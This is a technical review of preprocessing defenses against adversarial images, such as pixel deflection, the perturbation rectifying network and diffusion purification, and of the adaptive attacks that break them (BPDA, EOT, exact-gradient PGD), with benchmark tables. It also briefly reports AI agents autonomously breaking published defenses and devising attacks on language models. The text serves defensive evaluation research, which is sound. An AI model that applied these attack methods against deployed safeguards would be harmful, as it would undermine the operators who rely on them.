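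Mustafa and colleagues also ran attacks that took their super-resolution defense into account, but they did not run such attacks against pixel deflection. When the attacker knew both the denoiser and the super-resolution network, accuracy under iterative FGSM fell from 90.1% to 30.7%. They report much better results against BPDA and EOT, two techniques for attacking defenses that block or randomize gradients. With EOT, a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 lowered accuracy by only 8.9%. That is hard to believe, because in the same paper an informed attacker using single-step FGSM with a budget of 5/255 brought accuracy down to 49.5%. PGD is iterative and had a larger budget, so it should have lowered accuracy more, and the attack was probably not working properly.

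### Stronger attacks and newer baselines

Universal attacks have improved a good deal since Akhtar and colleagues trained the PRN. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, describe an attack called DM-UAP. For each batch of images, it slightly adjusts a copy of the network's weights, and then the images, so that the correct labels become easier to predict. Only then does it update the perturbation to make the network fail. The perturbation has to overcome many slightly stronger opponents, and it generalizes better as a result. At a budget of 10/255, the fooling ratios on undefended networks are:

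| Network | Original universal attack | DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 93.3% | 97.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 93.3% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 98.4% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 92.9% |

On GoogLeNet, the share of images that keep their label falls from about 21% to 7%. The gain is larger when the attacker has little data. In these experiments, with 500 training images, the original algorithm fooled GoogLeNet on 15.9% of images, while DM-UAP fooled it on 88.1%.

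An attack that is stronger against an undefended network is not always much stronger against a defended one. Zhang and colleagues compared DM-UAP with a simpler batch attack under three defenses. With JPEG compression, DM-UAP raised the average fooling ratio from 67.7% to 80.1%. With DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with an image-generating network, DM-UAP raised the ratio only from 37.8% to 39.7%. The experiment did not include the PRN or PD. The PRN did poorly against other unfamiliar algorithms, so there is little reason to expect it to withstand DM-UAP. PD's performance is harder to predict.

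Random pixel replacement still appears as a baseline, but not always in the form that Prakash and colleagues proposed. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) reports that it succeeds on 26–32% of attacked handwritten digits and 12–25% of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, while the paper's own method succeeds on more than 99% of the same kinds of images. However, this baseline turns random pixels black and includes no wavelet denoising, and the choice of replacement value made a large difference in the original tests of PD. The baseline's figures also come from a 2022 paper by other researchers, so the comparison is weak evidence about PD.

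In a more informative baseline from the same paper, Morimoto and colleagues made 25 copies of each attacked ImageNet picture, added random noise with an ℓ2 norm of 1 to each, and took a majority vote of the predicted labels. This recovered the original label for 98.8% of images attacked with iterative FGSM, 97.3% with DeepFool and 88.6% with Carlini-Wagner, so such attacks are a mild test of any defense. The iterative FGSM perturbations had an average norm of 0.235, but the attacked images lay so close to the decision boundary that a well-aimed step of about 0.001 corrected them.

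Other recent papers make different comparisons, though Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, still describe PD among the established preprocessing methods. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) uses added random noise as its preprocessing baseline. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) compares its defense with adversarial training and with methods that purify the image, using attacks aimed at the complete defense.

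When a new defense beats PD or the PRN on attacks computed for the undefended classifier, it has removed those perturbations more successfully or done less harm to clean images. This could matter to someone who expects attackers to reuse existing perturbations. Such a result is not evidence of security against an attacker who knows about the defense, because neither baseline provides any. Athalye and Carlini published a successful attack on PD in 2018, before either of the main comparisons here, and Borkar and colleagues themselves fooled the PRN on most images once they used its gradients.

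## What happens when the attacker accounts for the defense

Adaptive attackers compute their perturbations against the defense and the classifier together. Most need the gradient of the combined system. Prakash and colleagues designed pixel deflection to keep attackers from getting this gradient. The perturbation rectifying network (PRN) is an ordinary neural network, so anyone with a copy can compute the gradient directly.

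### Pixel deflection's missing gradient

Several earlier preprocessing defenses used differentiable transformations. Prakash and colleagues wrote that attackers easily get around these by "differentiating through them", which means taking the gradient through both the transformation and the classifier. For pixel deflection, they therefore chose a random transformation that they described as non-differentiable.

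Their description overstates how much of the gradient pixel deflection hides. Once the random choices are fixed, copying pixels is a linear operation, so the gradient of the loss for that run is well defined. If the program copies pixel B into pixel A, for example, the loss depends on B's value in both positions and no longer depends on A's original value. Soft thresholding also has a slope almost everywhere, which is 1 for coefficients above the threshold and 0 for those below it. Only the yes-or-no decision to replace a pixel, which depends on the activation map, has no useful derivative.

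The obstacle is partly practical. The published code denoises images with scikit-image, which doesn't compute gradients, so an attacker can't automatically compute the gradient of the whole program. The gradient would also change from run to run.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this effect. A defense has obfuscated gradients if its design leaves the attacker without a gradient that leads to adversarial images. They distinguish three kinds, each with its own remedy:

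| Kind | Cause | Attacker's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step with no derivative, or a misleading one | Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) |
| Stochastic gradients | Random choices that change with every run | Expectation over transformation (EOT) |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A very long chain of computations | Rewriting the problem in different variables |

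"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose designers had claimed security against informed attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

Prakash and colleagues compared their defense with two of the broken ones, the image transformations of Guo and colleagues and the random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% for both, although Guo and colleagues had expected their defense to hinder an informed attacker.

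### BPDA and EOT

Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through every step to obtain the loss. The backward pass starts at the loss and works back to the pixels, multiplying by the derivative of each step. BPDA runs the real defense on the forward pass and replaces it with a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass.

The simplest stand-in is the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. It works when the defense g changes the image only a little, so that g(x) ≈ x. For a classifier h and loss L, the approximation is

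∇ₓ L(h(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(h(z), y),  evaluated at z = g(x)

The attacker runs the defense on an image, computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image, and uses that gradient to change the original.

Suppose an image has one pixel and the defense rounds its value to the nearest tenth. The loss is the square of the rounded value. The pixel starts at 0.42, and the attacker moves it 0.02 per step in the direction the gradient indicates.

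The defense rounds 0.42 to 0.4, where the square has a slope of 0.8. The slope of the rounding step is 0, because a pixel slightly above or below 0.42 still rounds to 0.4. The exact gradient is therefore 0.8 × 0 = 0, and the attacker has no direction to follow. BPDA puts 1 in place of the rounding step's slope, which gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. This is positive, so the attacker raises the pixel:

| Step | Pixel | Rounded value | Loss | Exact gradient | BPDA gradient |
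|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 |

The first step has no visible effect, and the second raises the loss. Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each step points in a slightly wrong direction.

They also found that using the stand-in on both passes was much less effective, and useless against one of the defenses. In the example, an attacker who ignored the rounding on the forward pass might stop at 0.44, believing the loss had risen to about 0.19, but the classifier would still receive 0.4.

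EOT deals with randomness. A gradient from a single run reflects the random choices of that run, so the attacker averages over many. If t is a transformation drawn at random, then

∇ₓ E[L(h(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(h(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(h(tⱼ(x)), y)

where E is the average over all possible draws and t₁ to tₙ are the n draws that the attacker tries. Suppose four runs give gradients of 0.3, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 for some pixel. The average is 0.15, so the attacker raises the pixel. Someone who had only the second run would have lowered it. Against a defense that is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker can compute each of the n gradients with BPDA.

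### Why the identity suits pixel deflection

With the standard settings, the replacement step leaves about 99.9% of the pixels unchanged, so a derivative of 1 is exactly right for them.

The approximation is less accurate for the wavelet filter. Suppose the filter removes all differences within a two-by-two block of pixels, so each output pixel equals the block's average, and the classifier's gradients at the four output pixels are 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1. Raising any one input pixel raises each of the four outputs by a quarter as much, so the true gradient for every input pixel is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1)/4 = 0.2.

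The identity gives 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1 instead. PGD under an ℓ∞ budget uses only the signs, and three of the four are correct, so the block's average moves in the right direction at half the maximum speed. That is enough for an attack that takes many steps.

The randomness in pixel deflection also offers little protection. Any given pixel has at most about a 1 in 900 chance of being replaced in a run, so two runs produce very similar images. PGD also draws new replacements at each step, and their effects partly average out over many steps.

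Replacing only ten pixels had repaired most images attacked with iterative FGSM, but that attack stopped as soon as it fooled the undefended classifier. An adaptive attacker runs the real defense at every step and can keep going until the image stays misclassified after the pixel replacements.

A preprocessing defense can't easily avoid this problem by changing the image more. To keep the classifier accurate on clean images, the defender needs g(x) to stay close to x in most cases, and that closeness lets the attacker approximate g with the identity function when computing gradients.

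### The attack on pixel deflection

In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini published a test that used the code Prakash and colleagues had released. They ran PGD on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, using BPDA for the replacement step, and accuracy fell to 0%.

They also ran targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. These are harder than untargeted attacks and more informative on ImageNet, where many classes are so similar that an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of dog into another. Because the defense is random, they counted an image as a success only if it received the chosen label in 9 out of 10 runs. The attack succeeded 97% of the time. A majority vote over ten runs, which had helped in the original experiments, would therefore usually return the attacker's label.

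The perturbations were no larger than those in the original tests. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 image by 4 levels gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1,550, or 3% of the average image's norm. The iterative FGSM perturbations in the original tests were apparently the same relative size, and pixel deflection restored the correct label for most of those images. The large difference in accuracy therefore comes mainly from how the attackers computed the perturbation, though it probably also mattered that PGD continued to run after the first wrong label.

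The note is short and omits details such as the number of images. But Athalye and Carlini released their attack code, and the result fits what happened to the similar defenses from ICLR.

### Whether oblivious attacks matter

Prakash and colleagues did not claim to have tested informed attackers. They state in the caption to their comparison of defenses that the attacks were made without knowledge of the defense. The disagreement is about the value of tests against uninformed attackers.

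Athalye and Carlini argue that a defense is of little use if it withstands only an oblivious attacker, one who does not know the defense exists. Carlini and Wagner introduced this attacker in 2017 as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defenses fail even against it. They did not mean it as a standard for a good defense. Many published defenses already met that standard by 2018, so one more added little. As Athalye and Carlini use the term, even a black-box attacker knows that a defense exists. In their experience, defenses that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too.

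Borkar and colleagues, however, point out that a real attacker may know little or nothing about the defense. They consider universal perturbations the more practical threat because an attacker can compute one in advance and even print it as a sticker. Someone who downloads a ready-made perturbation for a popular classifier may not know what preprocessing a service uses.

Measuring how well a defense stops reused perturbations is worthwhile, but it provides no evidence about a determined attacker. Even the claim that pixel deflection stops reused perturbations is doubtful. In tests by Mustafa and colleagues, it failed on most images against diverse-input FGSM with momentum. An attacker using that method does not need to know about pixel deflection, only to suspect that the service might alter the image in some way.

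### Ordinary gradients through the PRN

An attacker with a copy of the PRN and the classifier can compute the gradient directly, without BPDA or EOT. Akhtar and colleagues trained the PRN by backpropagating the loss through the frozen classifier, and the attacker can continue the same calculation to the input pixels.

Borkar and colleagues tried this with the universal attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They attacked CaffeNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale and a target fooling ratio of 0.85, and gave the attacker the gradients of the defense:

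| System under attack | Fooling ratio |
|---|---|
| CaffeNet alone | 0.90 |
| CaffeNet with the PRN | 0.87 |
| CaffeNet with feature regeneration | at most 0.42 |

When the attacker accounted for the perturbation rectifying network (PRN), the PRN lowered the fooling ratio by only 3 percentage points. It had restored most of the lost accuracy against perturbations of the same size computed for the classifier alone.

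The comparison with feature regeneration is uneven. Borkar and colleagues had trained their own defense further, over several rounds, on perturbations computed against it, and it then withstood 600 passes of the attack. They don't report giving the PRN the same extra training, so some of the gap between 0.87 and 0.42 may come from that difference.

A universal perturbation is also a fairly weak test, because one pattern has to work on every image. For example, Borkar and colleagues attacked the trained denoiser of Liao and colleagues on ResNet-152 with sPGD, the universal version of PGD. They used the denoiser's gradients and a budget of 10, and accuracy was still 68.9%, compared with 79% on clean images.

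Athalye and Carlini attacked the same type of denoiser with perturbations computed separately for each image, at the much smaller budget of 4/255. They ran unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier. Accuracy fell to 0%, and every targeted attack succeeded.

There appears to be no published test of this kind on the PRN. The network would probably do no better, since it failed the easier test with universal perturbations and was never trained on perturbations computed for individual images.

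### Keeping the PRN secret

Akhtar and colleagues suggested keeping the PRN and its detector secret. Both are separate from the classifier, so a company could use a public classifier and still keep the defense secret.

Keeping a PRN's parameters secret offers limited protection, because the training method, the ImageNet images and the algorithm that produces the training perturbations are all public. An attacker could train another PRN for the same classifier, attack that one, and submit the resulting images to the real service. Carlini and Wagner used this kind of transfer when they bypassed ten detectors for adversarial images, and it worked even when the attacker did not have the detector's parameters. Nobody seems to have measured how well attacks transfer from one PRN to another, but universal perturbations often transfer between classifiers, which differ more than two PRNs trained by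 the same method.

Replacing a compromised PRN would also be slow, since training a new one takes at least five passes over the training images. If attacks transfer, the replacement would still be vulnerable to the old perturbations.

An attacker may not need to know anything about the PRN, and keeping its weights secret does not help against attacks computed without them. In *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, attacks computed for the undefended classifier, using an algorithm the PRN was not trained against, still changed about half of GoogLeNet's labels.

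### Relying on the detector

Akhtar and colleagues also argued that their detector finds stronger perturbations more easily.

An attacker can strengthen a perturbation by making it larger, but that may well make it easier to detect. An attacker with the PRN's gradient can instead compute the perturbation for the defended system. Borkar and colleagues made their perturbation more effective this way while keeping the budget at 10.

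An attack on the combined network also tends to produce perturbations that the PRN fails to remove, and these may leave less of a trace in the pattern the detector examines. No experiment has measured whether they do.

When the detector flags an image, the defense rectifies it with the PRN instead of rejecting it. Detection therefore doesn't stop an attacker who has computed a perturbation that survives the PRN.

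If the detector catches 98% of images carrying the perturbation that Borkar and colleagues computed, and the caught images are typical of the rest, the attack would change the labels of about 85% of all images (0.98 × 0.87), counting only those that go through the PRN. Some of the undetected 2% would probably change as well. If the detector caught every image, the total would be 87%.

An attacker who wanted to be sure could look for a perturbation v that fools the classifier on both routes, by maximizing

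L(C(x + v), y) + L(C(R(x + v)), y)

where C is the classifier and R is the PRN. The detector's decision would then hardly affect the outcome.

The tests by Borkar and colleagues with larger budgets also suggest that easier detection would not have helped. Adding the detector raised the PRN's restoration accuracy only from 0.603 to 0.604 at a budget of 15, and made no difference at 20 and 25.

A system that refused suspicious images would be harder to attack, because the attacker would have to fool the classifier and the detector at once. *Backdoor as Probe* offers a recent example of such an attack, although its defense edits the model instead of refusing images. The defense protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and produces a detection score p(x). *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes an attack that maximizes

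CE(x, y) − β · max(0, p(x) − τ)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, τ is the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm, and β sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. With β at 0, accuracy on attacked ImageNet images was 39.6%. At 0.1 it fell to 27.2%, so accounting for the detector helped the attacker. At 1 it rose to 34.7%, because the attack put too much weight on avoiding detection.

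The same method would work on the PRN's detector, because the cosine transform, the logarithm and the support vector machine's score all have usable derivatives almost everywhere. Finding a good loss might take trial and error. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss often made a detector look much more secure than it was.

Borkar and colleagues attacked only the rectifier, and no published study appears to have attacked the rectifier and the detector together. The case against PRN+det therefore rests on the rectifier's failure and on how the system uses the detector's output.

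### Cheap preprocessing in recent tests

More recent experiments on other kinds of preprocessing show the same difference between oblivious and adaptive attacks. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that run a small classifier on a local device and send an image to a larger model in the cloud only when the small one is unsure. The attacker lowers the small classifier's confidence to overload the cloud. On 1,000 images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the attack raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%.

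They then tested twelve preprocessing settings that need no training against PGD with a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps. The settings covered JPEG compression, fewer color levels, random noise, a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood), random resizing and padding, and a version of feature squeezing. The adaptive attacker used EOT with eight draws per step against the random defenses, and BPDA with the identity against JPEG, reduced color levels and the median filter.

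| Attack | Share of images sent to the cloud |
|---|---|
| Oblivious, JPEG at quality 50 (the best result) | 85.6% |
| Oblivious, random resizing or feature squeezing | 91–93% |
| Adaptive, any of the twelve settings | at least 99.8% |

The preprocessing had only a modest benefit, which the adaptive attack removed. The strongest settings also lowered the small classifier's accuracy on clean images by up to 6.1 points and raised the share of clean images sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points.

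Gu and colleagues tested neither the PRN nor pixel deflection. They measured how often images went to the cloud, not how often the system labeled them correctly, and lowering a classifier's confidence is easier than forcing a particular wrong label. The experiment is therefore better evidence about BPDA and EOT than about either defense.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports a similar drop in accuracy for AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. On 60 pages, an adaptive attack cut accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% when the defense was JPEG compression, and from 39.6% to 12.1% when it was random noise. The exact figures are uncertain with so few pages, but the 95% intervals before and after the attack do not overlap.

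### When an adaptive attack fails

A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. As Athalye and colleagues point out, one working attack is enough to show that a defense can fail, while its designers have to show that no attack works. They list several signs that a defense is only obstructing the attack:

- Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
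- Attacks fail on some images even with an unlimited budget.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial images that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The super-resolution results of Mustafa and colleagues, in which a single-step attack did more damage than PGD, show something close to the first sign.

Sometimes the fault is a bug in the evaluation code. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defense with such a bug that was accepted at a leading security conference. Changing one line of the code reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%.

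AI systems can now find some of these attacks without human help. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the code of 51 published defenses and counted an attack as successful if it cut accuracy to less than half its clean value. In the paper's first version, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the defenses. It often failed to make a defense differentiable, which is the problem BPDA addresses, and succeeded with only 22 of the 51.

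As of July 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates of 30% for Claude Opus 4 alone and 37% for a group of agents, with 87% on defenses rewritten as teaching exercises. These appear to be the latest published scores, and they probably understate what current models can do. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

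## Whether preprocessing can be made to withstand such attacks

Pixel deflection and the PRN both fail because an attacker can model the transformation they apply to the image, and small perturbations easily fool the classifier that receives the result. Researchers have tried making the transformation more random, training it on attacks against the whole system, and rebuilding the image with a generative model. Others change the classifier itself.

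### More randomness

Two runs of pixel deflection on the same image give very similar results, so an obvious remedy is to randomize more. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues studied whether that can work.

They began by repeating published attacks on five randomized defenses with EOT switched off. The original attack on Xie and colleagues' random resizing had used 30,000 gradient computations. Without EOT, the attack still succeeded every time with only 200. The attack on Guo and colleagues' transformations succeeded 99.0% of the time with 1,000 computations. As with pixel deflection, the random choices largely average out over the steps of an iterative attack.

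A defense has to change the image much more to slow an attacker down, and the classifier then starts to mislabel clean images. Defenders usually respond by fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images. But if this works perfectly, the fine-tuned classifier F satisfies F(t(x)) = F(x) for every image x and every random transformation t. The transformation then has no effect on the classifier's output, so any adversarial image that fools F without the transformation also fools it with the transformation.

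Gao and colleagues prove the trade-off in a toy model. Each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and centered on its class, which is +1 or −1. The classifier returns the number's sign. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. For σ = 1 and an attack budget of 0.5, their formulas give:

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Correct inputs that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
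|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Classifier refitted to the shifted inputs | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote over many runs | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

By their measure of robustness, shown in the middle column, the defense helps until voting removes the benefit. But the last column shows that the random number lowers the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets right, because it causes more mistakes than it prevents.

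Experiments by Gao and colleagues on real networks support the same conclusion. They tested BaRT, a defense that applies a random sequence of transformations such as blurs, noise and color shifts. They used up to six transformations on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a ResNet-34 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

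The same tradeoff would apply to pixel deflection. In the original tests, replacing many more pixels made the classifier mislabel far more clean images. Fine-tuning might recover the lost accuracy, but it would probably also remove whatever protection the extra replacements had added.

*Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a companion essay by the same researchers, notes that randomness still hinders attackers who can only query the system a limited number of times. The essay also makes an exception for randomized smoothing, in which a classifier labels many copies of the image with random noise added and the most common label is the result. A large enough majority proves that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 norm can change that result.

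These guarantees cover only small perturbations. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) lists certified accuracies for a smoothed ResNet-50 on ImageNet of 56% at an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 and 20% at 3.0, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 image by 4/255, the limit in the attack that defeated pixel deflection, gives a norm of about 6.1. The smoothed network was also adversarially trained, so its certified accuracy is not due to preprocessing alone. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes more generally that adding randomness rarely helps a defense unless there is a principled reason for it.

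### Rounding pixels to a fixed set of colors

Another defense, pixel discretization, tries to erase the perturbation completely by replacing every pixel with the nearest color in a short list of permitted colors, called codes. If the codes are far apart and the original pixels lie close to them, a small perturbation cannot change which code replaces a pixel.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, chose codes to suit each dataset. Their algorithm takes the most common color in the training images, discards all colors within a set distance of it, and repeats. They then attacked the result with BPDA, using a smooth approximation of the rounding step:

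| Images and classifier | Budget | Codes | Clean accuracy, before → after | Accuracy under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ordinary training | 0.3 | 2 | 99.2% → 98.8% | 0% → 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 2/255 | 300 | 95.0% → 91.3% | 4.2% → 7.6% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 300 | 87.3% → 87.3% | 45.5% → 46.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 1/255 | 300 | 94.5% → 89.3% | 27.5% → 34.8% |

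Discretization works on the digits because nearly every pixel is close to black or white. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.05 to 0.35, it is still closer to 0 than to 1. Photographs contain a wide range of colors, so they need many closely spaced codes to stay recognizable, and a tiny change then moves many pixels from one code to another.

The gain on ImageNet is the least reliable figure in the table, because that attack took a single step with a budget of 1/255. Chen and colleagues conclude that discretization is unlikely to help, except on the simplest images, if the classifier behind it is not robust. They expect the argument to extend to defenses that replace small patches of an image.

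### Making the gradients disagree

Guesmi and Shafique argue that randomized defenses fail because different random transformations tend to produce similar gradients, not because the defenses use too little randomness. A perturbation that works against one transformation therefore works against the others. They measure this "gradient consensus" by the squared cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

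Their defense, DRIFT, puts four small trainable filters in front of an unchanged classifier and uses them at random. Training rewards correct labels on clean and attacked images, and penalizes filters whose gradients align. They tested it on ImageNet with 40-step PGD at a budget of 4/255, on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, a newer type of network. Accuracy under adaptive attack was:

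| Defense and attack | ResNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | DeiT-S | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, BPDA with EOT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BaRT, BPDA with EOT | 6.0% | 11.2% | 5.2% | 7.3% |
| DRIFT, BPDA with EOT | 60.2% | 53.7% | 57.2% | 64.2% |
| DRIFT, EOT alone | 53.8% | 50.4% | 48.2% | 56.7% |

The results for JPEG and BaRT agree with the previous section. For DRIFT, the paper highlights the 60.2%, but the lower row is the one to use because the filters are differentiable, so BPDA only replaces a correct gradient with a worse one.

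Even about 50% would be remarkable for a few tiny filters, and there are reasons to doubt it. The theoretical argument covers only a perturbation computed on one filter and then applied to the others. An informed attacker would target all four at once, and gradients that point in different directions do not rule that out. Suppose two filters have perpendicular gradients, (3, 4) and (4, −3). Moving the image along their sum, (7, 1), raises both losses at the same rate. An image with 150,528 values has more than enough dimensions to do this for four filters.

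Guesmi and Shafique ran EOT, which approximates such a joint attack, and checked that the gradients match the measured slope of the loss. But with only four filters, an attacker could compute every gradient exactly at each step instead of sampling, and take many more than 40 steps. All of these figures come from the defense's designers, and outside researchers need to attack DRIFT before anyone relies on it.

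### Training on attacks against the whole system

In one of DRIFT's control experiments, Guesmi and Shafique dropped the penalties on aligned gradients. This left a method close to the PRN's, with trainable preprocessing, a frozen classifier, and training perturbations computed for the classifier alone. Accuracy on ResNet-v2 was 75.7% against an oblivious attack and 3.7% against an adaptive one.

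Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, changed the recipe at exactly this point. Akhtar and colleagues had trained the PRN on a fixed collection of perturbations. In joint adversarial training, the attacks keep up with the preprocessor:

1. Compute a perturbation against the current preprocessor and classifier together, choosing it to disturb the classifier's internal features as much as possible.
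2. Run the perturbed image through both networks.
3. Measure a loss that combines the wrong label, the disturbance to the features, and the pixel difference from the clean image.
4. Update the preprocessor only, and return to step 1.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, using ResNet-18 classifiers that were already adversarially trained. The table shows accuracy when the attacker had full access to both networks. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks. The right-hand column shows results for a classifier that was not used to train the preprocessors.

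| Preprocessor | AutoAttack, same classifier | PGD, different classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 43.3% |
| APE-G | 16.4% | 27.4% |
| NRP | 18.5% | 13.7% |
| Liao and colleagues' denoiser | 17.4% | 7.9% |
| Joint adversarial training | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The older preprocessors are neural networks with weaknesses of their own, which an attacker can use to amplify a perturbation. In one measurement, the average ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes) between attacked and clean images was 7.5 before preprocessing and 18.7 after.

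Joint training removes nearly all of this harm, but in both columns the classifier still does slightly better without a preprocessor. A variant trained the classifier and preprocessor together, then moved the preprocessor to other classifiers. This improved on using no preprocessor by at most 0.8 points, and sometimes did worse.

Zhou and colleagues ran all of these tests themselves, and only on classifiers that were already robust, so we don't know how joint training would affect a PRN in front of an ordinary classifier. Borkar and colleagues' feature regeneration units held up fairly well after similar training, which is somewhat encouraging, but only for defending against universal perturbations.

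### Rebuilding the image with a diffusion model

The identity function works as a stand-in for pixel deflection because the processed image is so close to the original. Generative purifiers change the image more. DiffPure, the best-known example, adds enough noise to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise in many small steps with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into natural images. The diffusion model generates much of the fine detail in the result.

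BPDA performs poorly against defenses like DiffPure, and computing exact gradients long required too much memory to be practical. The purifier runs a large network many times in a row, and standard software stores every intermediate result to compute the gradient. The original tests of DiffPure used an approximation that needs less memory.

In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) avoid the approximation. On the forward pass, they save only the image and the random noise at each step. On the backward pass, they reload one saved image at a time, rerun that step, compute its gradient, and move to the previous step. The attack takes about twice as long, but the graphics card memory it needs no longer grows with the number of steps.

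They attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with 100 steps and 20 EOT samples per step, and decided each label from 50 runs of the purifier:

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | BPDA | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure (continuous diffusion) | 93.3% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Discrete diffusion | 90.8% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Energy-based model | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% |

The energy-based model purifies an image by nudging it toward higher probability in 1,500 noisy steps. It would have seemed moderately robust if tested only with BPDA.

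Du and colleagues used exact gradients to attack DiffPure on ImageNet, at 4/255 with a ResNet-50, and cut its accuracy to 22%, compared with the 40.9% originally reported. They used only 100 images, so the 22% could be off by about 8 points either way. The drop is more striking because their sample seems to have been easier than the original one, with 77% accuracy on purified clean images compared with 67.8%.

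Still, 22% is well above the 0% that pixel deflection scored at the same budget. Diffusion purification seems to give an ordinary classifier some real protection, though much less than early results suggested, and it is slow. Guesmi and Shafique measured 5.5 to 17 seconds per image for DiffPure, depending on how much noise it added.

### Rebuilding it with a compression model

Learned image compression can rebuild a picture with less computation. One network reduces the image to a compact code, and another reconstructs the image from it. Some of these models produce smooth, blurry reconstructions, while others generate plausible texture, such as the leaves of a tree. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found in *Keep It Real* that the models that generate texture are considerably harder to attack.

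Their best evidence comes from a model called CRDR, which has an adjustable level of realism. They placed it in front of a ResNet-50 and attacked 5,000 ImageNet images at 4/255, with exact gradients and increasing numbers of PGD steps:

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

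The high-realism setting's advantage comes partly from its higher clean accuracy, but it also keeps about 31% of that accuracy after 400 attack steps, compared with only 17% for the low-realism setting, so realism does seem to matter. The main comparisons in *Keep It Real* use ten steps, which overstates the defense's robustness by a factor of nearly two. But accuracy levels off after about 100 steps, and several attacks designed for compression models were not much more effective. By comparison, JPEG's accuracy fell to 0.3% at 400 steps.

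Results for a second compression model, Hyperprior, show that high accuracy under attack in such tables can be misleading. Under a ten-step attack with exact gradients, its accuracy at 4/255 was 78.8%, slightly higher than without an attack. Replacing the gradients with random numbers made no difference, so the original gradients contained no useful information. Räber and colleagues then trained a separate network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradients in a BPDA attack, which reduced accuracy to 1.0%.

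CRDR processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while one of the diffusion purifiers takes over an hour. But as with joint adversarial training, it did not help classifiers that were already robust. When Räber and colleagues placed it before eleven leading robust classifiers, it lowered the accuracy of every one.

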